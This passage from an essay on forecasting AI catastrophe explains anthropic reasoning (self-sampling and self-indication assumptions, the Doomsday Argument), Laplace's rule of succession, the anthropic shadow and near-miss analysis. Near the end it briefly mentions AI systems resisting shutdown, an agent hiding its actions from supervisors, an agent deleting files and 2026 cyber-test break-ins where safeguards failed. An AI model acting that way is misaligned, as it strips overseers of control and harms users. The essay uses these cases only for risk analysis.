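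Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it does. As Armstrong (2017) defines it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers who might exist, not just those who do. To calculate this, she can multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the size of her class on that hypothesis, and then apply the SSA fraction. (Some authors use the name SIA for the multiplication alone.)

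Armstrong discusses an example in which a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Someone who wakes up in one of these rooms should give heads a probability of 1/2 under SSA, because the coin is fair. Under SIA she should give it 1/3, because only one of the three possible people is created if the coin lands heads.

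She then learns that she is in room 1, which the machine fills either way. Under SSA, she was certain to be in room 1 if the coin landed heads and had a 1/2 chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Under SIA, it rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Bayes' theorem rules out the answer many people find intuitive, which is 1/2 both before and after she learns the room number. SSA gives 1/2 only before she learns it, and SIA only after.

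### The Doomsday Argument

A forecaster considers two possible totals for all the humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Her own birth rank is about 100 billion, and based on her other evidence she gives the smaller total a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

Under SSA, her chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so:

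(1/9) × 1,000 ≈ 111 to 1, or 99.1%

Under SIA, she first gives the larger total 1,000 times more weight because it contains 1,000 times as many people. That changes the odds on the smaller total from 1 in 9 to 1 in 9,000, a probability of about 0.01%. Her birth rank then multiplies them by 1,000:

(1/9) × (1/1,000) × 1,000 = 1 to 9, or 10%

The two factors cancel, and she is back where she started. (Neither calculation uses the fact that no catastrophe has ended humanity so far, which raises the separate problem of the anthropic shadow.)

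The argument doesn't depend on there being only two totals. Suppose she begins with a prior that gives equal probability to every tenfold range. Lacki shows that under SSA the chance of a total of at least N is then about:

births so far / N

If our place in the order of human births is typical, the chance that the total number of humans ever born will reach 1.09 trillion is about 10%, and the chance that it will reach 109 trillion is about 0.1%.

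Another version, by the physicist J. Richard Gott, uses a confidence interval. If our position in history is random, there is a 95% chance that we aren't in the first or last 2.5% of births, which means that between 1/39 and 39 times as many people are still to come as have already been born. Lacki answers with a parable about a teacher who thinks it would be just as strange to live at the exact centre of history. The teacher is 95% confident that the number of future births is not within about 10% of 109 billion, the number so far, but would accept either zero or many trillions. Both intervals would be valid for a random draw, so the choice between them depends only on which position seems special. The Bayesian version avoids this problem because any particular rank, whether early, central or late, is less probable in a larger population.

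Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the philosopher John Leslie's reply to the objection that people who don't exist yet can't have any bearing on what we should believe now. In Leslie's example, an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. If everyone with an emerald bets on living in the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, even though the 5,000 weren't alive when the three placed their bets. But Lacki points out that the later emerald holders are certain to exist, whereas the Doomsday Argument is about whether the later people will exist at all.

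### What each assumption costs

SSA favours hypotheses with fewer observers, and Lacki applies it to the extreme case of solipsism, the view that the forecaster is the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. Suppose she gives solipsism a one in a billion chance. A random observer is certain to be her if solipsism is true, but has only a 1 in 100 billion chance of being her if 100 billion people are real. SSA therefore multiplies the odds of solipsism by 100 billion, to 100 to 1. If she counts moments of experience instead of people, the factor rises to around 3 × 10¹⁷.

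Lacki describes how to avoid concluding that solipsism is probably true, even under SSA. Solipsism has many versions, one for each person who might be the only real one. Someone who accepts SSA can divide her one-in-a-billion prior for solipsism equally among 100 billion versions. Only one of them fits her experience, which cancels the factor of 100 billion by which SSA favours solipsism. Lacki rejects the Doomsday Argument for a related reason. A short history and a long one both contain a person with the reasoner's birth rank, so that person's existence doesn't favour either. Lacki thinks the argument could still work for an outsider who drew a person at random from all of history.

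SSA also seems to give people strange powers. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines Adam and Eve as the first two people, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They firmly decide to have one unless a wounded deer walks past their cave. If the deer has a one in a million chance of appearing, and they would otherwise have 200 billion descendants, then SSA puts the odds at about 100,000 to 1 in favor of the deer appearing, because it would be so unlikely for them to be the first two of so many people.

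The best-known objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher, also from Bostrom. In this thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the options to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them to cancel the experiment that would decide between the theories, because SIA already makes the more populous one a trillion times as likely. If they ran it anyway, and it favoured the less populous theory with only a one in a million chance of error, the philosopher would still give odds of a million to one against that theory.

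Defenders of SIA accept this result or limit it. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that any other view must accept the Doomsday Argument and even stranger conclusions. But Lacki, who rejects both assumptions, notes that the Doomsday Argument is also presumptuous, in the opposite direction. Someone who applied SSA strictly would have to suspect a hoax if astronomers found a civilisation that filled a galaxy. Both assumptions also fail if the number of observers is infinite, as Armstrong notes, and SIA fails even if only the expected number is infinite.

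Researchers still use both the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), for example, applies them side by side. SIA is more convenient for forecasting humanity's future because its extreme preference for large populations cancels out once the forecaster takes her birth rank into account. This convenience isn't evidence that SIA is true.

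### Counting AI minds

If AI minds can be conscious, they might belong in the reference class, and there could be very many of them. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if machine intelligences commonly outlast their makers, a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological. Including AI minds in the reference class can reverse the result of the Doomsday Argument.

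The table's illustrative figures split the 90% probability of a larger total equally between a future in which AI replaces humanity and one in which humanity survives.

| Future | Before the argument | SSA, AI minds counted | SSA, only humans counted | SIA, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends early with no successors (200 billion humans) | 10% | 99.1% | 18.2% | 10% |
| AI replaces humanity early (200 billion humans, then 199.8 trillion AI minds) | 45% | 0.45% | 81.8% | 45% |
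| Humanity survives (200 trillion humans) | 45% | 0.45% | 0.08% | 45% |

Even with the same assumptions about AI, the argument gives opposite results depending on the reference class. If the class includes only humans, the argument makes replacement by AI very likely, because that future contains few humans. If the class also includes AI minds, the argument makes the same future very unlikely.

Even where the argument favours an early end, it provides no evidence about the cause. The 10% in the top row might consist of 4% for a disaster caused by AI and 6% for pandemics, nuclear war and everything else. SSA with AI minds counted would raise these to about 40% and 59%, but the ratio would stay at two to three. A forecaster who thinks AI is the main danger needs other evidence for that.

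A typicality argument that predicts few observers after us does not necessarily predict a disaster. The forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* lists other possibilities: AI might never become highly capable, might consist of only a few minds, or might spread everywhere without being conscious. The post leans towards a further option, that this way of reasoning is a poor guide to a civilisation's future.

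A commenter there considers a case with 10¹¹ humans, followed in one universe by 10⁵⁰ conscious AI minds and in another by unconscious AI. Humans who reason as in the Doomsday Argument are certain, to about 39 decimal places, that they are in the universe with unconscious AI. Yet if both universes existed, half of those humans would be wrong. The post's author replies that only a tiny fraction are wrong if we count every observer instead of just the humans. Their disagreement about whose mistakes should count is again a disagreement about the reference class.

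### Pereira's argument against superintelligent AI

Pereira uses typicality to argue that people will probably never create superintelligent AI, which he defines as AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The first difficulty for his argument is that humans don't look typical even now. Animals vastly outnumber us, and if many of them are conscious, a random observer would almost certainly not be human.

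His solution is to change what the random draw picks. SSA picks an observer. A refinement by Bostrom picks a moment of an observer's experience, so that someone who lives for 80 years counts for more than someone who lives for a second. Pereira also weights each moment by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. The chance of finding oneself in a mind of kind K is then:

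(number × duration × size) for K / the sum of the same product over all kinds

If there were 1,000 mice for every human, all with equal lifespans, and a human mind were 10,000 times the size of a mouse's, the chance of being human would be 91%. If a human mind were only ten times the size, the chance would be 1%. Nobody knows how to measure the size of a mind. Pereira suggests that Φ, a quantity from a theory of consciousness called integrated information theory, might work as a measure.

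He then argues that if people create one superintelligent AI, many will probably follow, with minds so large that their experience would make up most of the conscious experience that ever exists. But human experience should be fairly typical of all conscious experience, so AI experience probably won't make up most of it. He concludes that people will probably not create even one superintelligent AI.

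For example, a forecaster might start with a 50% chance that superintelligent AI will arrive and think that it would account for 99.9% of all experience. Being human is then 1,000 times less likely if it arrives than if it doesn't, so her probability that it will arrive falls to 0.1%. But that calculation leaves out animals. If animals account for 99 times as much experience as humans in either future, being human has a probability of 1% without superintelligent AI and 0.09% with it. That makes being human only 11 times less likely with superintelligent AI, so her probability falls to 8%. If she also weights the two futures by how much experience they contain, as SIA would suggest, it stays at 50%.

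Pereira considers two ways in which superintelligent AI could exist without making humans atypical. The first is that AI might run simulations full of human-like minds, but he thinks these would be too limited to make humans typical, because no computer can simulate a world as complex as its own in real time. The second possibility is that AI might not be conscious, as John Searle's Chinese Room argument is meant to show. Searle imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, and that people could build a conscious machine from something closer to biology.

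He accepts that his argument does not establish what would prevent superintelligent AI. It might be too hard to build, or humanity might destroy itself first. His conclusion also applies to the universe as a whole. Human-like experience could be typical overall even if Earth were one of the rare planets that produced superintelligent AI, so the argument is weaker evidence about our own future than it first appears.

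### Mogensen's argument from importance

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) replaces birth rank with importance. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to her could make to the total value of human history. People today seem unusually important because humanity can now destroy itself but hasn't yet spread to other planets. Those who think this generation will decide whether AI goes well for everyone who follows are making a similar claim.

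His two totals are 100 billion and 100 trillion people, and he assumes that 10 billion of them live through the dangerous period. Those 10 billion make up 10% of the smaller total but 0.01% of the larger one. Under SSA, finding oneself among them favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. A prior probability of 5% for an early end rises to 98.1%.

This looks like the Doomsday Argument again, and one might expect SIA to cancel it. Mogensen argues that it can't:

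1. SIA favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000.
2. A person knows that she is "here now", in a place and time that only she occupies whichever total is right. Under SSA this favours the smaller total by 1,000 and uses up the effect of SIA.
3. Her being here now already implies that she comes before anyone who exists only if the total is large. Learning her birth rank therefore adds nothing, and the Doomsday Argument fails.
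4. Her being here now doesn't imply that she is important. Learning that she is favours the smaller total by a further 1,000, and SIA has nothing left to cancel it.

The last step is doubtful. The fraction of people who occupy her exact place and time is one over the total. If that person is important on both hypotheses, the fraction who occupy it and are also important is the same. Together, the two facts favour the smaller total by a factor of 1,000 once, not twice. Mogensen defends the step by arguing that "here now" doesn't tell her which period she is in, so her importance is a separate discovery. But once she has made that discovery, it seems that the number of people who fit all her evidence should decide the matter, and that number is one on either hypothesis.

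Mogensen looks for a way to avoid the conclusion while accepting the argument. Doubting that we can influence the long-run future would help. If institutions absorb the effects of everything we do, our importance is ordinary, and people in a long future would often have as little influence as we do. Supposing that every period is as dangerous as ours doesn't help, because a 15% risk of extinction per century would give humanity a less than even chance of lasting another 450 years and a less than 1% chance of lasting 3,000.

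For example, the 95% for a long future might consist of 85.5% for one that people today can influence and 9.5% for one that they can't. If the argument divides only the first by 1,000, the probabilities, rescaled to total 100%, are 34% for an early end, 65% for a long future beyond our influence, and 0.6% for a long future that depends on us. Mogensen leans towards doubting our influence, but he isn't sure whether this would make reducing extinction risk a low priority.

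### Conditioning on everything one knows

The statistician Radford Neal thinks the choice of reference class shouldn't matter. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) argues that this choice reflects at most an ethical judgement, unlike a Bayesian prior, which reflects beliefs about the world. He argues that an ethical judgement is no reason to change one's mind about a fact.

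He proposes that a person should condition on everything she remembers, however trivial. Her evidence is then that someone with exactly these memories exists. He calls the method non-indexical because it leaves out the further fact that she is that person. In the Doomsday example, the first 100 billion births take place on either hypothesis, so a person with her memories is equally likely to exist on both, and the probability of the smaller total stays at 10%. The three futures in the table above also keep their original probabilities, whether or not AI minds are conscious.

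Neal also shows why this usually agrees with SIA. Let C be the number of people in the reference class and D the number who have exactly her evidence. Under SSA each hypothesis gets a factor of D/C, which depends on the class. Under SIA it gets:

C × (D/C) = D

The class disappears, as long as it includes everyone who could have had her evidence.

Neal's method shares some of SIA's presumptuousness, since it favours theories on which observers are common. He accepts this when the theories differ over how densely observers occur in a universe of a given size. When they differ over the size of the universe, he thinks the thought experiments are too extreme to support a clear conclusion. Combined with the lack of any visible aliens, his method makes him somewhat pessimistic about our future, though it supports less pessimism than the Doomsday Argument does.

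Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a variant in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They also condition on all of a person's memories, but they add the probability that she is the one selected from all observers. For a person called Alice with birth rank k, in a humanity of N people in total, the likelihood is:

P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | she exists) = ε × 1/N, if N is at least k

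Here ε is the tiny probability that the person with Alice's rank has all her other characteristics. Because ε is the same for both totals, only 1/N changes their relative probabilities, and the probability of the smaller total rises to 99.1%, as under SSA. Brewer and colleagues call the effect of 1/N mild, which is true for someone whose other evidence already fixes N fairly closely, but not for someone comparing totals that differ by a factor of 1,000. Neal's method gives the smaller total a probability of 10% and theirs gives it 99%, although both use everything Alice knows.

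The selection factor is meant to stop observers from drawing strong conclusions from their existence alone. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows only that she exists. If her prior spreads belief evenly over many powers of ten, Neal's method without the factor would make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in every thousand suitable planets. With the factor, she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer.

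Selection reintroduces the reference class, but Brewer and colleagues argue that the class does no harm if it is large enough for the question. Alice could count only *Homo sapiens* or the whole genus *Homo*. Her fraction of the genus equals her fraction of *sapiens* times the fraction of the genus that is *sapiens*, so the wider class only adds information about another quantity. By this rule, someone who asks whether AI minds will outnumber humans has to include AI minds in the class.

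But a class can also be so large that the effect disappears. If it includes 10²⁰ animals that live in either future, Alice's chance of being selected differs by only 0.0002% between the two human totals, so the probability of the smaller total stays at 10%. Armstrong likewise notes that SSA behaves more like SIA as the class grows. Brewer and colleagues could reply that with a known number of animals, the human share of the class depends on the human total, and that the prior should reflect this. The forecaster would then have to use her prior to settle the question she had settled by choosing a class.

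They also accept some odd consequences. The last human alive, if she knew she was the last, should lower her estimate of how many people came before her. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about countries should think it 75% likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. They reply that any statistical method misleads people who happen to get unusual data, and that few people do. For example, if everyone in history guessed that humanity's total would be at most 20 times their own birth rank, 95% of them would be right. The earliest 5% would be wrong, and we can't tell from our birth rank alone whether we are among them.

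### Choosing several classes without bias

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, defends the Doomsday Argument and thinks the reference class problem is harmless. He asks readers to rank people by how far south they were born. He was born at about 56°N and could count himself among Scots, Britons, Europeans or all of humanity. In each class, the number of people born south of him is a reasonable estimate of the number born north of him, and the estimates differ because each is for a different group.

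Someone who uses the number of people to his south to estimate the number to his north will get a bad estimate only if he picks the southern boundary because it is close to him. Counting from the Mediterranean, for example, would leave few people to his south and wrongly suggest that few live to his north. Simpson thinks people make this mistake when they count only those born since the invention of nuclear weapons and conclude that the end must be near. We can see the landmarks we have recently passed, but not the ones ahead that we narrowly miss, such as the arrival of strong AI. This warning also applies to starting the count at a recent AI breakthrough. It doesn't settle whether AI minds belong in the reference class, because that depends on who counts as an observer, not on when the count starts.

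Simpson also claims that the argument still holds under SIA, and he estimates the resulting risk of a global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. He compares civilisations to urns of numbered balls. SIA favours a universe with more balls in total, but many small urns can hold as many balls as a few large ones, and together the small urns contain more balls with any given low number.

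This works if we hold the total number of observers fixed. For example, 2 × 10¹⁷ observers could form a million civilisations of 200 billion people or a thousand of 200 trillion. The small civilisations would contain a thousand times as many people with a birth rank of 100 billion, so a 10% prior on small civilisations again becomes 99%. If we instead hold the number of civilisations fixed at a thousand, there are a thousand people with that rank whether the civilisations are small or large, and the probability stays at 10%. The second calculation looks more natural, because the number of civilisations that reach our stage seems to depend more on planets and biology than on how many people come later. On that view, SIA still cancels the argument.

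### From probabilities to decisions

Armstrong thinks people are arguing about the wrong thing, and that they should ask what to do instead of what probability to assign. He returns to the machine that creates one person on heads and two on tails. It offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They are identical, so they all make the same choice. If each pays £x, a person who wants to maximise everyone's total gain expects:

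½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy at any price below £2/3, as if tails had a probability of 2/3. A person who cares about the average gain expects:

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

She should buy only below £1/2. They agree about the coin and the machine, but they bet differently because one of them counts a gain twice when two people receive it.

He treats the Doomsday Argument in the same way. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives to reach the larger total, and another pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability occurs. With the earlier figures, that probability is 90%. Someone who cares about total welfare values the coupons equally. Someone who cares about average welfare values the unrelated coupon about 100 times as much, because £1 raises the average far more when fewer people ever live. This preference makes her look as if she expects doom, even though she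 still gives survival a 90% chance.

The Presumptuous Philosopher also becomes less strange. A selfish philosopher would bet on the two theories at even odds, but one who cares about everyone's total gain would bet on the theory that predicts more people even at very unfavorable odds. If that theory is true, a vast number of others like him win the same bet.

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no rule for assigning purely self-locating probabilities is rationally compelling, and that in practice these probabilities only express a person's goals. Her view would explain why the long debate between SSA and SIA remains unresolved, though anyone convinced by either assumption will reject it.

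Armstrong's theory still needs an outsider's probability for the coin or for humanity's survival. In the Doomsday example, that is the original 10% for an early end, which has to come from ordinary evidence about pandemics, wars and AI. If a forecaster publishes only the 99% she gets after applying SSA, readers can't tell how much of it comes from evidence about AI and how much from her birth rank. Publishing the 10% lets them apply SSA themselves if they accept it.

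## What the absence of a catastrophe so far shows

AI has not caused a catastrophe for humanity. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to turn a record of this kind into a probability. By his rule of succession, an event that hasn't happened in n years has this chance of happening in the next one:

1 / (n + 2)

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. The philosopher Norton recounts that Laplace placed the start of history five thousand years ago. That gave him about 1.8 million past sunrises and a chance of about 1 in 1.8 million that the sun wouldn't rise the next morning.

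This is the formula used earlier for the next developer on a list, with years in place of developers and no events so far. It uses the same uniform prior, here on the yearly probability p. The chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. For n + 1 years, the average is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that n years without an event are followed by another. The chance of an event in the next year is therefore 1/(n + 2).

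### The starting date

To apply the rule to AI, a forecaster has to decide when the count begins.

| Start of the count | Quiet years | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence | 76 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 2012, deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 67% |

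Every row has zero catastrophes, so the estimates differ only because of their starting dates. Someone who started counting with a model released this morning would get an estimate of 50%.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, recommends starting the count when the event first became much more likely. For nuclear war, that would be when a second country acquired the bomb. For AI, people disagree about whether that moment came in 1950, came in 2022 or has yet to come. The post suggests averaging over several plausible dates, which gives 8.1% for the three dates in the table. It adds that one could give more weight to dates that make the absence of a catastrophe less surprising. This raises the average to 13.5%, because it favors recent dates, which give higher estimates.

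The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the event. Suppose she lists ten independent ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, none of which has happened since 2022. She gets an 84% chance of at least one catastrophe next year if she applies the rule to each way separately, but 17% if she applies it once to all ten together.

Even the unit of time matters. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. To remove the discrepancy, they recommend this formula for the chance of at least one event in the next t years, after T years with none:

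t / (T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe next year if the count of years without one starts in 2022, and 1.3% if it starts in 1950. Gott's version of the Doomsday Argument leads to the same formula. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

All these figures are high because of the prior. Laplace's rule gives any event a 50% chance in its first year, so it would have given even odds of nuclear war in 1950. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that a uniform prior treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as equally likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed. The rule also implies that anything possible will eventually happen, since the chance of t more quiet years falls towards zero as t grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*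 (2024) discusses an alternative that allows for the event never happening. If a forecaster gives a 50% prior probability to a catastrophe never happening and uses Laplace's prior for the rest, four quiet years leave a 2.8% chance of one next year instead of 17%.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes using other reference classes to choose a more sensible first-year chance, 1/m. After n years without a catastrophe, the estimate becomes 1/(n + m). (The post's main text adds 2 to the denominator, but the first-year chance would then not be 1/m.) With a first-year chance of 0.1%, the estimate is 0.10% counting from 2022 and 0.09% counting from 1950. The starting date hardly matters because the estimate depends almost entirely on the forecaster's initial 0.1%, and very little on the record of years without a catastrophe.

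### Rising capability

Laplace's rule treats the years as exchangeable, so 1950 and 2025 count equally as years without a catastrophe. But the computers of 1950 couldn't have ended human control of anything, and a record of 76 years without a catastrophe from weaker systems doesn't show that more capable ones are safe.

One way to allow for this is to measure exposure instead of time. Suppose the yearly risk has doubled every year since 2022. If the first year counts as one unit of exposure, the four years so far add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the next year alone will add 16. Putting these into Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 16/31, or 52%. Other rates of change give:

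| Yearly change in risk | Chance next year, counting from 2022 | Chance next year, counting from 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 3.2% | Almost 0 |
| None | 20% | 1.3% |
| Grows by 10% | 24% | 9.1% |
| Doubles | 52% | 50% |

If risk doubles every year, the starting date barely matters, because the latest years contain most of the exposure. The forecaster needs to know the growth rate instead, and a record with no catastrophes can't supply it. More capable models push the risk up and better safeguards push it down, so even the direction is open to argument. (The percentages are still inflated by the generous prior, so the comparisons between them are more useful than the numbers themselves.)

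There may also be a threshold of ability below which AI cannot cause a catastrophe. If no model has reached it, the absence of a catastrophe so far was certain whether or not models above it are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the record provides no evidence about those models.

### The anthropic shadow

The historical record could also mislead us even if the risk were constant, because nobody would be left to find a human extinction in it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we therefore underestimate how often such events happen. They focus mainly on natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

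In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability P of occurring in some period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in the past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a supervolcano has a probability of 1/2 of erupting in a million years, and an eruption leaves survivors one time in ten, the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, as the frequency that survivors would typically find. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe us out.

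They accept that the anthropic shadow does not affect some other evidence. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from a passing black hole by studying the stars around us, and they would get the same answer whatever had happened on Earth.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is a reliable guide after all. He compares four cases, changing one feature at a time:

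1. Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times, and a fraction f of the tosses are heads. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to f.
2. Jacob's dog has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads, but this time she never barks. Silence is more likely when there are few heads. But Jacob has already counted the heads, and once he knows that number, the coin's bias makes no difference to how likely the dog was to stay quiet. His estimate should still be f.
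3. Jill lives on Mars, which faces no danger, and studies eruptions on Earth. Eruptions play the part of heads, and fatal eruptions the part of barks. She finds that eruptions occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal, so she should estimate f as well.
4. Jack lives on Earth and has the same records. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption and he couldn't. But they know all the same facts about Earth's history, and both know that Jack and Jill exist. He knows in addition that he is Jack, and she knows that she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack's estimate should match Jill's.

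This seems to conflict with the factor of 5.5, but the two are compatible. If the true rate is 1/2, survivors should expect to find a rate of about 1/11 in their records. It doesn't follow that survivors who find 1/11 should infer 1/2. Suppose life has lasted through eleven periods with one eruption, and the chance of surviving an eruption is one in ten:

| | If the true rate is 1/2 | If the true rate is 1/11 | Favours |
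|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 |

The shadow argument uses only the middle row. That row is correct and favours the higher rate, but the argument leaves out the much stronger evidence from survival. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect.

It also explains why our survival differs from ordinary cases of survivorship bias. In one of his examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence for the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, it would be very good evidence. Both samples end up including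 only people who haven't had a fatal heart attack, but only in the second could the diet have affected whether the people he picked reached 100. Whether humanity survived this long likewise clearly depends on how dangerous the world is.

Trying to avoid the anthropic shadow can mean discarding evidence. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how often a cosmic event might destroy every planet in a region of space. They relied on how late the Earth formed rather than on the fact that no such event had happened here. This gave an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. Thomas shows that using the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang without such an event here raises the minimum to 4.5 billion years.

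### A safe world and a dangerous world

Thomas's argument still depends on assumptions about self-location, and a small example shows where they matter. Suppose each planet's history lasts two decades, with one inhabitant in the first and, if life survives, another in the second. Life always survives in the safe world, but in the dangerous world each planet has a 50% chance of losing all life after the first decade. A forecaster thinks the two worlds are equally likely and then learns that she lives in a second decade.

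If she treats survival like any other chance event, its probability is 1 in the safe world and 1/2 in the dangerous one, so surviving lowers the probability that her world is dangerous from 50% to 33%. The table compares this result with those under the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

| Method | Probability of the dangerous world, with one planet | With very many planets |
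|---|---|---|
| Survival as an ordinary chance event | 33% | 33% |
| SIA | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, everyone in the reference class | 33% | 40% |
| SSA, only second-decade people in the class | 33% | 50% |

The number of planets matters under SSA because a world with many planets is almost sure to contain some survivors. With 100 planets, the dangerous world has 100 people in first decades and about 50 in second decades, so a third of its people are survivors, compared with half in the safe world. The probability of the dangerous world therefore falls from 50% to 40%. If the reference class contains only survivors, everyone in it is a survivor in both worlds, and the probability stays at 50%.

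Only that last result is the full anthropic shadow, in which the forecaster learns nothing from survival. To get it, she has to assume that very many planets face the same level of risk and exclude everyone who lived before the danger from her reference class. It's hard to see a reason for choosing that class other than to produce the result. Two forum posts, *Against Anthropic Shadow* and *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, also argue against the shadow.

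Thomas relies on a different principle, that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, when they already know who they are. He is not much concerned about what follows for someone who doesn't know who or where she is. A committed defender of SSA could reject this principle and would then favour worlds with fewer people. But that is the Doomsday Argument, and it would shift Jill's estimate on Mars as well as Jack's, so the shift doesn't depend on whether a person's own existence was at stake. Thomas also has to assume that "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" are equally likely whatever the eruption rate. Someone could deny this, but she would need a reason to think that being Jack is evidence of a higher rate.

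### Accidents that leave survivors

The anthropic shadow, if it exists, applies only to events that leave few or no observers. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave the other nine tenths to record it. In the model by Ćirković and colleagues, the correction factor for such a disaster would be at most 1.1, and for one that killed a thousand people the correction would be negligible. The presence or absence of such accidents is therefore ordinary evidence, subject to the usual problems of detection and disclosure.

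Suppose a dangerous world has a 30% chance each year of an AI accident that kills at least a thousand people, and a safe world has a 2% chance. The probability of four years without such an accident is 24% in the dangerous world and 92% in the safe one. After four such years, a forecaster who initially gave the dangerous world a 50% probability should lower it to 21%.

She would be wrong to stop there if she thinks AI might cause a catastrophe without causing smaller disasters first. Suppose she splits her 50% prior on danger equally between a gradual danger, which produces accidents at the 30% rate, and a sudden one, which produces accidents at the same rate as in the safe world until the catastrophe.

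| | Before | After four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 61% |
| Gradual danger | 25% | 8% |
| Sudden danger | 25% | 31% |

The total risk falls only from 50% to 39%, and most of what remains is the kind that gives no warning. People who expect warnings should find the quiet years more reassuring than people who don't, even though the record is the same for both.

### Near misses

A near miss contains two pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. Something went wrong, and something else stopped it from getting worse. If near misses happen at a rate of k in T years, and each has a probability r of turning into a catastrophe, then the yearly risk is approximately:

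(k / T) × r

Suppose historians count 40 close calls with nuclear weapons in 76 years, none of which led to nuclear war (the count is illustrative). If nothing else is known about r, the chance that a close call leads to war, Laplace's rule puts it at 1/42, and the yearly risk is 40/76 × 1/42, or 1.25%. With 400 close calls, the yearly risk would be 1.31%. Ignoring close calls and applying the rule to the 76 years gives 1.28%. More close calls mean more chances for a catastrophe, but they also lower the estimate of r because none led to war, and the two effects almost cancel.

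A list of near misses adds information only when we can estimate r, the chance that a near miss would have become a catastrophe. If an investigation finds that three independent safeguards remained, each with a 10% chance of failing, r is 1 in 1,000. If only a single officer's judgement remained, r might be 1 in 5. The list can also show a trend. If near misses become ten times as frequent while r and the effort to detect them stay the same, the risk has risen tenfold.

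For AI, r may not stay the same. The break-ins during cyber tests in 2026 were near misses because safeguards failed but the damage stayed small. If operators limited the damage by easily regaining control, that protection may last. But if the damage was small because the models weren't able to do more, the protection will weaken as they improve, and a long run of harmless incidents will become less useful for predicting the next one. NASA's managers made the mistake of relying on similar evidence when they treated partly eroded seals on the Space Shuttle as proof of a safety margin.

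Small accidents also predict large ones only as far as they share causes. If an AI agent deletes a company's files because it misread an instruction, that is evidence of carelessness, but only weak evidence about whether a more capable system would deliberately resist being shut down. An agent that hides its actions from its supervisors is closer to the second case, even if it does no harm. For forecasting a catastrophe, the cause of an incident is often more informative than the size of the damage. People also make repairs after accidents, so a safer year can follow a bad one.

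### "Past technologies turned out well"

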